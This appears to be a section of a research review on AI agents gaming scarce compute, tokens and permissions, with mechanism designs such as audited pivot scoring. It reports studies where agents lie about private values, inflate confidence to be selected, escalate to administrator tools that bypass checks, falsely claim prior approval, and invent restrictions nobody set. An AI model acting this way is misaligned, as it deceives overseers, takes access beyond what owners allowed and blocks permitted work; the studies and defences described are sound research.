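In the simulations described so far, agents exaggerate because the researchers programmed them to maximise a payoff. A language model has no such programmed payoff, so only experiments can show what it asks for when supply is short. A complete test of shortage gaming would give each agent a private need, tell it how the allocator divides the resource, and compare its request with its need. Huang and colleagues' experiment lacks only the private needs.

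### A race for compute

Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share a server with 20 TFLOPS of computing power (one TFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second). In each round, every agent requests between 2 and 8 TFLOPS without seeing the other requests. If the total is 20 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If the total T is higher, an agent that requests r gets

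r × (20 / T)².

The proportional rule would multiply each request by 20 / T, so squaring that ratio reduces allocations further. If all five agents request 8, T is 40 and each gets 2. If they had all requested 4, each would have got 4. Gaming changes each agent's share under the proportional rule, but here it also leaves 10 of the server's 20 TFLOPS unused.

The harsher cut still doesn't deter large requests. Suppose an agent requests r and the other four request a total of S, which is at least 8 because each requests at least 2. While r + S is below 20, the agent gets more by asking for more. Above 20, it gets 400 × r / (r + S)², which rises with r as long as r is smaller than S. Since r is at most 8 and S is at least 8, requesting 8 is the best choice whatever the others do.

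| Each of the other four requests | Agent gets by requesting 4 | Agent gets by requesting 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2 |

If one agent doubles its request from 4 to 8 while the others stay at 4, the total rises by only a fifth. The server then cuts the request by 31%, so the agent gets about 5.6 instead of 4. To remove that gain, the server would have to use the fourth power of 20 / T instead of the square.

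Huang and colleagues told the agents to do their own task well and to keep total requests within the server's capacity. One prompt put the agent's own task first, another put capacity first, and a third didn't rank the two goals. Each condition had three runs of five rounds. The server worked more efficiently when the prompt put capacity first or left the goals unranked, but none of the prompts eliminated the cuts. After every round, the agents saw a report of what each agent had received and how large the cut had been, but some still kept their requests high.

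Huang and colleagues see this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent waits for the others to make the sacrifice. That explanation fits the agents that put their own task first better than it fits those that put capacity first. An agent that cares most about staying within the capacity of 20 has no reason to ask for 8 when the others ask for 4. These agents may have misjudged one another or given their second goal more weight than the prompt did, but nine runs are too few to tell.

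The large requests weren't false either. Every extra TFLOPS improved an agent's score, so each agent needed at least 8 and said so. The experiment tests whether agents will hold back for the common good, while shortage gaming involves asking for more than one can use.

### Alliances in a queue

In Huang and colleagues' simulation of a GPU queue, agents A, B and C each have a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and the next 24 cost $150 each. An agent starts with $180, exactly enough for six cheap hours, and earns $500 when it finishes the first stage. Four expensive hours would cost $600, so an agent can finish its job only by running both stages at the cheap rate. The agents queue in the order A, B, C. An agent that has just completed a stage goes to the back and may move one of the others to the front, which the paper calls a guarantee.

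In six trials, A used its guarantee four times, always for C. Two motives appeared in its logged reasoning: winning an ally and unsettling its rivals without losing anything itself. C often used its own guarantee for A in return. When guarantees were free, the usual order was A, C, A, C, which used up all 20 cheap hours and left none for B. When a guarantee cost $80, A finished its job but C completed only the first stage.

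The three jobs need 30 cheap hours and there are only 20, so at least one agent has to go without, though Huang and colleagues count B's exclusion as a failure of the system. If no agent used a guarantee, the three first stages would take 18 hours, the remaining two hours would be too few for a second stage, and no agent would finish. The alliance completed two jobs. The trials show that agents told only to look after their own profit can use a priority rule to help one rival and block another, without having to make a false claim.

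### False reports about private information

Agents did make false claims in another of the paper's simulations. One agent could see the value of every square on a map, from −1 to 2. In each round, it reported values for four squares to a second agent, which had no way to check them. The second agent picked a square, and the first then took one of the remaining squares. Both agents had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Over eight trials of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 values the first agent reported were false.

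In one round, the first agent reported a square worth 2 as worth 0, and a square worth 1 as worth 2. Its partner took the square worth 1, leaving the square worth 2 for the first agent. The team would have scored 3 either way, so the lie moved a point from the partner to the first agent without breaking the instruction to put the team first.

All eight trials gave the first agent the same motive to lie, so they can't show how many values it would have misreported by mistake if it had nothing to gain.

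### Confidence that decides whose work is selected

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* makes this kind of comparison in the setting described earlier, where six agents offer material in answer to a query and the platform selects the two that state the highest confidence that their material is relevant. The researchers used 200 web-search queries and a mixture of Qwen and DeepSeek models. They saved each agent's material and its first stated confidence, then asked the same model for its confidence again under different payoffs. In one condition, nothing depended on the answer. In another, the agent gained only if the platform selected it. A third added a score for accuracy.

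When the agents were asked again with nothing at stake, their reports changed by an average of 0.185, up or down, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore measured inflation against this second answer. When only selection counted, reports rose by an average of 0.218, and 95.8% of the agents that had been below the cutoff for selection moved above it. When the accuracy score also counted, reports rose by 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that had been below the cutoff still crossed it.

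In the neutral condition, a version of the earlier test, a request has no effect on the allocation. Ordinary error would have appeared in the neutral answers too, so the rise of 0.218 is strategic inflation. Compared with the race for compute, this is much better evidence that language models will misreport private information to get something scarce, at least when a prompt tells them what they stand to gain.

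Inflated confidence also makes the platform choose worse material. In a second test, six specialist agents diagnosed faults in a database and the platform passed on two of the diagnoses. To isolate the effect of the payoffs, the researchers replaced the language models' reports with those of a program that always chose the report with the highest expected payoff. The selected diagnoses met the benchmark's standard for success 62.7% of the time when the payoff rewarded both selection and accuracy, and 90.7% of the time under a scheme that rewarded honest reporting.

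Making the agents' beliefs more accurate does not remove the problem. When agents first discussed their confidence with one another and revised it, their error fell by about half. But with the same payoff for selection and accuracy, the program's reports led to the right selection, given the revised beliefs, in only 2.5% of queries.

### Why an accuracy score fails near a cutoff

The experiment used the *Brier score*, which is 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported confidence and y is 1 if the material turns out to be relevant and 0 if it doesn't. An agent judged only by this score does best by reporting honestly. If it believes the probability is q and reports q + d, its score falls by d² on average, so an exaggeration of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.01.

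Selection works differently because an agent gets either the whole benefit or none of it. Call the benefit b, and let η be the weight of the accuracy score in the agent's payoff. If an agent has to exaggerate by d to cross the cutoff, doing so pays whenever

b > ηd².

If b is 1, deterring an agent that has to exaggerate by 0.1 to cross the cutoff takes a weight of 100, and deterring one that has to exaggerate by 0.01 takes 10,000. However large the weight, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by crossing it.

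In the web-search experiment, b and η were both 1, so crossing the cutoff increased an agent's payoff at any distance from it. An agent that knew the cutoff and maximised its payoff would always have crossed, but only about half of the agents did. In a separate test, the agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report, and 75.3% crossed. Agents that are better at working out their incentives may therefore inflate their reports more.

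### Audited pivot scoring

The paper's solution, *audited pivot scoring*, combines several payments. Suppose that the platform can select one agent, which gains a benefit of 1. An agent believes that its material has a 60% chance of being relevant, and its strongest rival has reported 70%. The agent is considering whether to report 75%. The scheme works as follows:

1. The platform selects the agent with the highest reported confidence.
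2. It deducts the benefit of selection from that agent's payoff, so that selection is worth nothing in itself.
3. It audits each agent's material with a fixed probability, whether or not it selected that agent and whatever the agent reported. An audit reveals whether the material was relevant.
4. If an audit shows that the selected agent's material was relevant, it pays that agent 1. The agent in the example expects 0.60 from this on average.
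5. It makes the selected agent pay the pivot charge, which here is 0.70, the rival's reported confidence.
6. It pays every audited agent an accuracy score.

The platform makes the payments in steps 4 and 6 only after an audit, so it divides them by the probability of an audit. If it audits 30% of the material, a payment of 1 becomes 3.33. The average payment is then the same as if the platform had checked everything.

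The table compares the agent's expected payoff under this scheme and three simpler ones, with an accuracy weight of 1.

| Payments | Payoff from reporting 60% | Payoff from reporting 75% | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit of selection and accuracy score | 0.76 | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy score, with the benefit deducted | 0.76 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
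| Audited pivot scoring | 0.76 | 0.64 | −0.12 |

Under audited pivot scoring, the agent that exaggerates is charged 0.70 for a place worth 0.60 to it, and it loses another 0.02 in accuracy. If it really believed its material had a 75% chance of being relevant, the place would be worth more to it than the charge.

The pivot charge alone couldn't ensure honest reports. Any report below 70% leaves the agent unselected and uncharged, so it would have no reason to prefer reporting 60% to reporting 5%. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a belief of 16.5% could report anything from 1% to 36% without loss. The accuracy score makes the true belief strictly better than any other report in such a range. The paper proves that under the full scheme, an agent's single best report is its true belief, whatever the other agents report.

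### The trade-off with a simpler scheme

In the table, deducting the benefit and rewarding accuracy are enough to make honest reporting the best choice. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier published this simpler scheme, known as compensated scoring, in 2011. The paper compared it with audited pivot scoring on the same 200 queries. The language models chose their own reports. They could look up the payoff of each possible report but were not told which was highest.

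| Result | Selection and accuracy score | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as under honesty | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |

Compensated scoring produced more accurate reports than audited pivot scoring and led to the honest selection more often. Both schemes nearly eliminated crossing of the cutoff, but fewer agents crossed it under audited pivot scoring.

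The argument for the more complicated scheme, audited pivot scoring, is that it is less sensitive to agents' mistakes in estimating their payoffs. Suppose an agent crosses the cutoff by exaggerating by 0.01. Under compensated scoring it loses only 0.0001, so a tiny mistake in estimating its payoff could lead it to cross. With the pivot charge, it loses about 0.01. The researchers tested this by adding random errors to the payoff estimates of the program that chose the reports, which changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring.

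Both schemes depend heavily on the platform knowing what selection is worth to an agent. When the platform misjudged this benefit by 5%, the program's reports led to the honest selection in 46.5% of queries under audited pivot scoring and about 15% under compensated scoring. In the example with beliefs of 60% and 70%, a hidden benefit of slightly more than 0.11 would be enough to make exaggeration worthwhile again. An agent has a hidden benefit if being selected now brings it more work later and the platform has not included that in its calculation.

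Auditing less often saves money but makes payments more variable. At an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments in the web-search test was 15.4 times as high as with full auditing, and in more than half of the rounds the platform audited nobody. The proof of honesty does not account for this risk because it assumes that agents care only about their average payoff.

The proof also assumes that agents care only about the current round, finish their work before they report, and don't collude. The scheme doesn't balance its budget, so the platform may have to pay out more than it collects. Like any charge, the scheme works only if AI agents respond to the payments. The language models in these tests did so because their prompts described the payoffs.

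### Bidding less together

In the Kelly mechanism, an agent's share of the resource equals its share of all payments. Agents that have bid each other up can therefore all cut their bids in half, and each will keep the same share while paying half as much. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested whether language models could lower their bids together without talking to one another.

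In the two-agent version, both agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro and valued the whole resource at 2. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gets half the resource, worth 1, for a profit of 0.5. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at this equilibrium. When the goal was total profit over many rounds, agents changed their bids slowly and the outcome depended on their opening bids.

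Another prompt covered ten rounds and explained that everyone would profit if all the agents lowered their bids. It advised the agent to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. With this advice, the agents came close to the best joint outcome. In one run, an agent cut its bid to 0.1 while the other bid 0.2. It got only a third of the resource, but its profit rose to about 0.57. It decided to stay at 0.1, reasoning that both would make 0.90 if the other agent matched it.

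The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that language models can carry out a plan for mutual restraint, which is easier than inventing one. With more than two agents, cooperation broke down when each agent saw only the total of all the bids. Agents that share a server would be in the same position if the allocator published only total requests or the fill rate.

### Crowding without false requests

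Agents can also waste scarce capacity without overstating their needs. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to finish it on one of two servers. The larger server could do six jobs and the smaller one two. The larger server had just recovered from a failure. The agents saw an outdated status report that still listed it as down, but they also saw a record of a successful request, which showed that it was working again.

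Eight of the nine jobs could have been finished. But Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to the larger server and finished about six jobs per group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite overused the smaller server instead, sending it 147 of 216 requests, and finished an average of 4.88 jobs.

Self-interest doesn't explain why all nine agents would choose the larger server. If the other eight choose it, the ninth has a two in three chance of getting its job done there, while the smaller server is certain to accept its job. The agents couldn't see one another's choices, and at first they didn't know how many jobs remained. Telling them there were nine made no difference to Haiku, which always chose the larger server, and had no consistent effect on Luna.

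The agents in a group all received the same prompt, so they tended to give the same answer. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by adding a random number to the prompt without saying what it was for. The nine agents in a group saw either the same number or nine different ones. The table shows the average number of jobs finished in the two models that responded.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different number for each agent |
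|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Each server's overall share of requests was nearly the same whether the agents in a group shared a number or had different ones. The gain came from agents within a group choosing different servers. In a related test, Sol never chose the smaller server when its number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. With a shared number, most of a group could therefore choose the smaller server at once. Haiku's and Luna's choices hardly changed with the number. An explicit rule that used the numbers to assign every agent to a server raised the average to 7.46 jobs for Sol and Haiku.

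An allocator could easily mistake this crowding for shortage gaming. It would receive nine requests for six places on the larger server, although all nine jobs are real and the servers together have room for eight. A rule that gives agents a reason to report truthfully wouldn't help, because no agent has misstated its need. The allocator has to assign agents to servers or give them some way to choose different ones.

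Information about demand can make the crowding better or worse. In a version without a server failure, 16 Luna agents chose between the same two servers over several rounds. When they could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 went to the larger one. The ten whose requests it rejected then all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all switched back. All 12 groups did this, and they finished their jobs later than groups that couldn't see the counts. But when a failed server had recovered, agents could tell from the same kind of information that it was working. In one version with Haiku, this cut the share of missed deadlines from 74.0% to 19.8%. As with the stock levels that the Shanghai stores could see, whether an allocator should share information depends on how agents respond to it.

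Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied crowding over a single resource. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request one unit from a supply of one or two. An agent won the round if it requested a unit and supply covered all requests, or if it didn't request one and requests exceeded supply. Requests exceeded supply in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones.

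Mori and Johnson compare these figures with a random policy that matches average requests to supply. With three agents and one unit, each agent would request the unit a third of the time, and requests would exceed supply in 25.9% of rounds. But that policy is designed to prevent overload, and the agents' goal was to win rounds. If all three agents choose at random to maximise their own wins, the equilibrium is for each to make a request half the time, which leads to overload in half of all rounds. The smaller models' result is close to this equilibrium. The larger models did worse, but the comparison between model sizes did not hold other conditions constant, and it used older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

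### Stated payoffs and deployed agents

All these experiments were simulations, and the prompts told the agents what to aim for and usually how the payoffs worked. A company that deploys an agent to fix a software bug would more often describe the bug without mentioning a reward for obtaining tokens. The results show that language models can respond strategically to an incentive that a prompt spells out, but not whether a deployed agent would work out for itself that its budget depends on its estimate and raise the estimate for that reason.

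The coding agents underestimated their token use when no budget depended on their predictions. The agents that reported their confidence inflated it when selection depended on the answer. An agent's stake in its report may therefore matter more than a general tendency to ask for too much. A deployed agent could acquire such a stake if it reads in its prompt that only the most confident proposals will get compute. Training that rewards completed tasks could have a similar effect if agents complete more of them when they request more tokens.

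A company could test its own agents for this inflation as described earlier, by guaranteeing to fill every request and seeing whether the requests shrink. It would have an advantage over the researchers who studied the Shanghai stores, because it could give an agent the same task many times and change only the allocation rule.

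## AI agents asking for tools and permissions

Letting one agent read a folder does not reduce other agents' access, so there is no capacity to divide and the uniform rule has no direct counterpart for permissions.

The approver's reason to refuse a request is the risk of granting it. An agent that can delete files may delete the wrong ones. An agent that can read private data and post to the web may leak that data if it reads a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Security engineers therefore follow the principle of *least privilege*. *SkillScope* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's classic statement of the principle, that a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

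An agent can honestly request more access than a task needs, because the access it needs depends on how it plans to do the task. To find the date of a meeting, for example, an agent could look in the user's calendar or search the user's email. If it plans to search the email, it can truthfully say that its plan requires access to the mailbox. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an allocator shown only the more intrusive plan will confuse what the plan needs with what the task needs.

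The agent also has no reason to avoid a surplus, because unused access costs it nothing and its owner carries the risk.

### When one broad request beats several narrow ones

The approver's time can be scarce even though permissions are not. Suppose an agent will need five folders, one after another, and waits four minutes for each approval. Five narrow requests take 20 minutes. One request for the whole drive takes four minutes if the approver agrees, and 24 if the approver refuses and the agent then has to make the five narrow ones. Even if the approver refuses half of all broad requests, asking for the drive first takes 14 minutes on average.

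With n folders, the broad request is faster on average if the chance of refusal is below 1 − 1/n, which is 80% for five folders. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the wait, so a quicker approver reduces the time that a broad request saves but doesn't eliminate it.

The risk of refusal has a similar effect. If the agent needs all five folders and asks for each one separately, and the approver refuses one narrow request in ten at random, the agent gets all five only 59% of the time. A single broad request is more likely to get them all, even if the approver refuses 30% of broad requests.

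The broad request may not be worthwhile for the owner. If access to the whole drive carries a one in 1,000 chance of a leak that would cost $50,000, the owner loses $50 on average. With time valued at a dollar a minute, the broad request saves at most $16. An agent judged only on finishing quickly would still ask for the whole drive. This is closer to hoarding than to phantom ordering, because the agent asks for the extra access in case it needs it.

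Approvers do run short of attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, the experimenters replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The participants weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own automated approver. Neither point explains why refusals fell as participants saw more prompts.

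Each narrow request therefore leaves the approver with less care to give the next one. Inflated requests in a supply chain waste the scarce good, whereas a broad permission request saves the approver's care but increases risk. Many users make that trade. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them.

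### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose tools with limited access when they aren't required to. They built 544 simulated scenarios with six tools each. Three tools gave limited access and three gave more, such as administrator rights. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the job alone. The researchers counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-access tool before trying all three limited ones.

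Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Agents turned to powerful tools more often after narrow ones failed. Every narrow tool returned a temporary error the first time an agent called it and worked the second time, while the powerful tools worked at once. In one run, a model tried to enrol a student with the ordinary tool and got a message that the service was briefly unreachable and that it should retry. Instead, it called an administrator's tool that skipped the enrolment checks. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to one 13 times after trying one narrow tool and 35 times after trying two. Fewer runs were left at each stage, so the switching rate rose even faster than these counts.

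Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make an agent less confident in narrow tools. A calculating agent might respond in the same way, even if the response could look like panic, because two failed tools are some evidence that the third will fail as well, and using the powerful one had no downside for the agent.

The researchers then tried to change the behaviour. Instructing models to prefer narrow tools and retry them before escalating helped, but less so after tools had failed. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help, since a model can learn to refuse harmful tasks without learning to do harmless ones with little access. In one Qwen model, the training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

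Training aimed at the problem worked better. It rewarded models for finishing with narrow tools and penalised them for escalating early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a smaller reasoning model ended at 18.9%. However, the narrow tools in training also failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned that a second try always succeeds, which isn't true of real tools.

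### Why the broader option is attractive

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied *skills*, written guides to how an agent should do a kind of task, what limits apply and which tools to use. Each of ten models chose skills for 600 requests about email, online shopping or files. In a separate test of 1,543 requests, the researchers assigned the skill and the models chose the tools. The prompts didn't ask for the narrowest option.

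The models chose too broad a skill, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. They went beyond the tools required in 43.8% to 61.2%.

Broad tools in this benchmark are easier to use. An agent has to name the folder and the account to count the messages in a folder, but it can call the tool that summarises the whole inbox without naming anything. When the broad tool needed fewer details, models failed on 75.0% to 97.8% of requests, compared with 4.5% to 50.9% when the narrow choice was straightforward. When agents chose between skills, failure rates rose from 3.3% to 16.7% for clear requests to 75.3% to 87.3% for vague requests whose wording suggested a wider scope than the task required.

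The benchmark's designers deliberately made the broad options tempting, so these rates don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. Li and colleagues also conclude that when models fail, they always choose too much privilege, but their failure rate doesn't count choices that were too narrow. By subtraction, Qwen 3.6-Max chose too little in about 29% of the tool requests. Some of the excess may therefore come from models simply misjudging what a task requires.

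*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied access to private data such as bank and health records. It gave seven models 720 requests and compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that the user's literal words required. The models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. They called almost no extra tools when the request was precise, but 2.7 times as many as necessary when it was vague.

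The literal standard is strict. For "Give me an update on my finances", it allows only the checking account balance, though many users would want to see their savings too. When the researchers asked people about a sample of the extra calls, respondents said they wouldn't have wanted 93.3% of those made for precise requests and 63.9% of those made for vague ones.

Zhang and colleagues explain the extra calls by comparing the costs of two mistakes. If missing a necessary call costs m and making an unnecessary one costs u, an agent should make a call whenever the probability that it is necessary exceeds

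u / (m + u).

If missing a useful call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent should make any call with more than a 10% chance of being useful. The excess calls would then be a safety margin. The researchers didn't measure how the models weigh these two errors, so this is an interpretation of the results, not a demonstrated cause.

They also tested whether making agents justify each call would restrain them. Four models handled the less precise requests under four conditions.

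| Instruction | Tools called relative to the minimum | Share of necessary tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 94% |
| Justify each planned call | 2.42 | 96% |
| Remove unnecessary calls | 1.74 | 91% |
| Justify, then remove calls the user's words don't support | 1.68 | 89% |

Having the agent justify its calls, with no other change, slightly increased the number of excess calls. An agent can find a reason for nearly any call, and once it has written one down, it tends to go ahead. Nearly all of the improvement came from telling the agent to remove calls, but this also made it drop some that it needed.

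### What agents tell an approver

These three benchmarks measure which tools agents choose, but not what agents tell an approver about their needs. The agents already had access to every tool and did not have to convince anyone that they needed one. A model that picks the administrator's tool when it is freely available might request much less access if it needed approval, or it might describe an ordinary need as urgent.

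Research on what agents write about permissions is more relevant, but it mostly concerns other kinds of statement. *The Agent Knew* (2026) includes a case in which an agent got approval only after it had acted, then reported that it had permission beforehand. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that agents sometimes erred towards caution, writing down restrictions that didn't exist when they summarised their work for a later session. The original prompt said only that some actions needed approval. Adding a sentence that specified which ones cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8%, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often.

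An approver has good reason not to rely on the agent's account of a request. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 language models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks when they saw the actual request but only 30% when they saw the agent's description of it.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes an automated approver that reads the agent's stated reason, the user's task and the exact access requested. It judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses unsafe access however necessary it seems, and allows clearly safe access even when the need is unclear. An agent can therefore gain by exaggerating its need only when the access is neither clearly safe nor judged unsafe.

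A direct test of exaggeration would give an agent a task that needs one folder and require it to ask an approver for access. In some runs, the approver would answer at once and always grant narrow requests. In others, the approver would answer slowly or refuse often. Because the task would be the same in all runs, if the agent asked for more folders or gave stronger reasons with the slow or strict approver, the cause would be that it expected delay or refusal.

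### Narrow defaults, expiry and review

A narrow default gives an agent only the access its task should require before it asks for anything, so even a persuasive agent can't misuse a password it never received. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is easier for agents than for employees, because an agent's task arrives as text and a program can work out the permissions from it.

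The default has to be accurate, though. The approver gets more requests if it is too narrow, and the agent is likely to use the excess if it is too wide. Zhang and colleagues gave models lists of permitted tools, and an exact list removed nearly all unnecessary calls. When they added spare tools to the list, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion. Developers often fail to set narrow permissions even for ordinary software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found that only 6.6% of the cloud applications it examined set permissions separately for each function, while 23.3% used wildcards, which grant a whole group of actions at once.

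An agent gains less from collecting permissions early if they expire before it needs them. But if permissions expire quickly, the agent has to ask again, and it may start asking for longer periods instead of wider access. Expiry also doesn't fix many faulty approvals. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, reviewed 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed, which an earlier expiry might have prevented. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did.

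An allocator can also withdraw permissions that an agent hasn't used. This avoids asking the agent what it needs, but the agent can fake use too, by opening a file now and then to keep its access. The results with spare tools suggest that agents will use unnecessary permissions even when they aren't trying to keep access. The allocator therefore learns more by checking whether the agent could have done the task without a permission than by checking whether the agent used it.

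### A price for breadth

A pivot charge would be zero for a permission that takes nothing from other agents, but an allocator can charge for the risk to the owner instead. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community proposed such a charge for access to secret documents. Employees would receive tokens to spend on access, and riskier access would cost more tokens.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) adapts this for agents. Each agent has a small set of permanent permissions and a budget that refills over time. Extra permissions use up units of the budget for every minute the agent holds them, with a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The system also forbids any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out, whatever the agent's budget. The rate is multiplied by 1.5 when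 a session has one of these three elements and by 3 when it has two.

In one example, an agent has to repair some software and has already read untrusted text. Permission to read the code costs 1.5 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, then adds permission to write, which raises the cost to 14 units a minute. It gives up both permissions six minutes later, for a total cost of 93 units. Asking for both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would cost 240 units.

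Most of that saving comes from returning the permissions early. If an agent asked for both at the start but returned them after 12 minutes, its total would be 144 units, so asking in stages accounts for only 51 of the 147 units saved.

The design discourages narrow requests because the price rises with each recent request. The increase is meant to slow down an agent hijacked by a hidden instruction. In the simulated attack, the eighth request in a row cost nearly three times the basic price. An honest agent that discovers one by one that it needs eight folders would pay the same surcharge, which gives it a reason to ask for all of them at once. The design does spare the approver some attention by combining requests that the budget can't cover. In the simulation, the approver saw one suspicious request for 22 private code repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

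When approval is faster, a smaller charge is enough to discourage overly broad requests. In the five-folder example, the broad request saves the agent up to 16 minutes, so the charge has to be worth more than that to the agent. If an automated approver answers in 15 seconds, the saving is only one minute. Anthropic reports that its automated approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid participants and was equally effective late in a session. It also stopped an agent inside the company that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but had chosen a role with full administrative control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should also measure how often such a system refuses legitimate requests and how much work it leaves to users.

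Parkinson and colleagues' proposal uses illustrative numbers, and they note that agents might ignore the prices or save units by leaving the task unfinished. A company could test whether agents ignore the prices by using the method of *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). In some runs, agents see a privilege cost from 1 to 10 beside each tool, and in others they see a typical response time in the same format. If agents choose narrower tools only when they see privilege costs, they are responding to the costs and not just to the extra text.

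## Does the supply-chain model apply to AI agents? Each premise tested

The argument that AI agents will game a shortage as firms do has five premises:

1. The agent knows its need better than the allocator does.
2. The agent gains if it receives more than an honest request would bring.
3. The allocator relies on the request, so a larger request brings a larger allocation.
4. A false request costs the agent little.
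5. The agent chooses its request with the outcome in view.

If all five premises hold, the agent will ask for more than it needs. A retailer facing the proportional rule easily meets them because it knows its customers, loses money on each missed sale, orders from a supplier that can't see its stockroom, can often cancel what it doesn't want, and has someone who thinks about how much to order. Each premise is open to doubt for an AI agent. If one is false, the agent might still inflate its requests out of habit or error, but the supply-chain argument is no reason to expect it.

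### What the agent knows about its need

Agents are poor at predicting their own needs, as Bai and colleagues found when they asked agents to forecast their token use. More capable agents aren't reliably better at this. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents at each step of a task to predict a range for the resources they would still use. The correlation between an agent's capability and how well it judged its budget was only about 0.35. An allocator with records of similar tasks may be able to predict an agent's needs better than the agent can.

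An agent can game its request without having an accurate estimate of its needs. If it believes it needs 50 units and asks for 100, it has inflated its request, even if the task turns out to take 120. The argument still works with the weaker premise that the agent has an estimate the allocator can't see.

Researchers can find out what an agent believes by asking before anything depends on the answer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes such a test for customer-service agents. Each of 18 models read a company's policy and a customer's record, then answered a neutral question, such as whether the company owed the customer a refund. The researchers counted a later denial as a lie only if the model had first answered correctly. When the company stood to gain from a refusal, some models rarely lied, while others lied in several lines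 of business. Researchers testing for shortage gaming could likewise ask an agent to estimate its needs before telling it that supply is short.

### Where an interest in more resources could come from

An agent has no use for tokens once its task is over, so it isn't obvious why it would want more of them. It could want them because of its training, a user's instructions or a payoff stated in the prompt.

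Training gives an agent an interest in resources if it rewards finished tasks and more resources help the agent finish them. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of training with training that also penalises exceeding the budget. They trained two small Qwen models to operate simulated apps by writing code. Each run had a random budget of tokens, steps or calls to the apps, and the agent could see how much remained.

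Agents rewarded only for success spent about the same amount whether the budget was large or small, and often exceeded it. Agents that lost reward for overspending stayed within budget more often and generally completed more tasks within it. They also learned to economise on steps, making about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps and about 1.5 with a budget of 32. Their restraint carried over to budgets and tasks they hadn't seen in training. Lamb and colleagues note that the developers of some leading models, such as Kimi K3, also penalise spending.

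Developers can train agents to be frugal, but this is a weaker objection to the second premise than it looks, because these agents learned to respect a budget that someone else had set. If an agent had a say in its budget, the same reward that taught it to spend frugally could encourage it to make large requests.

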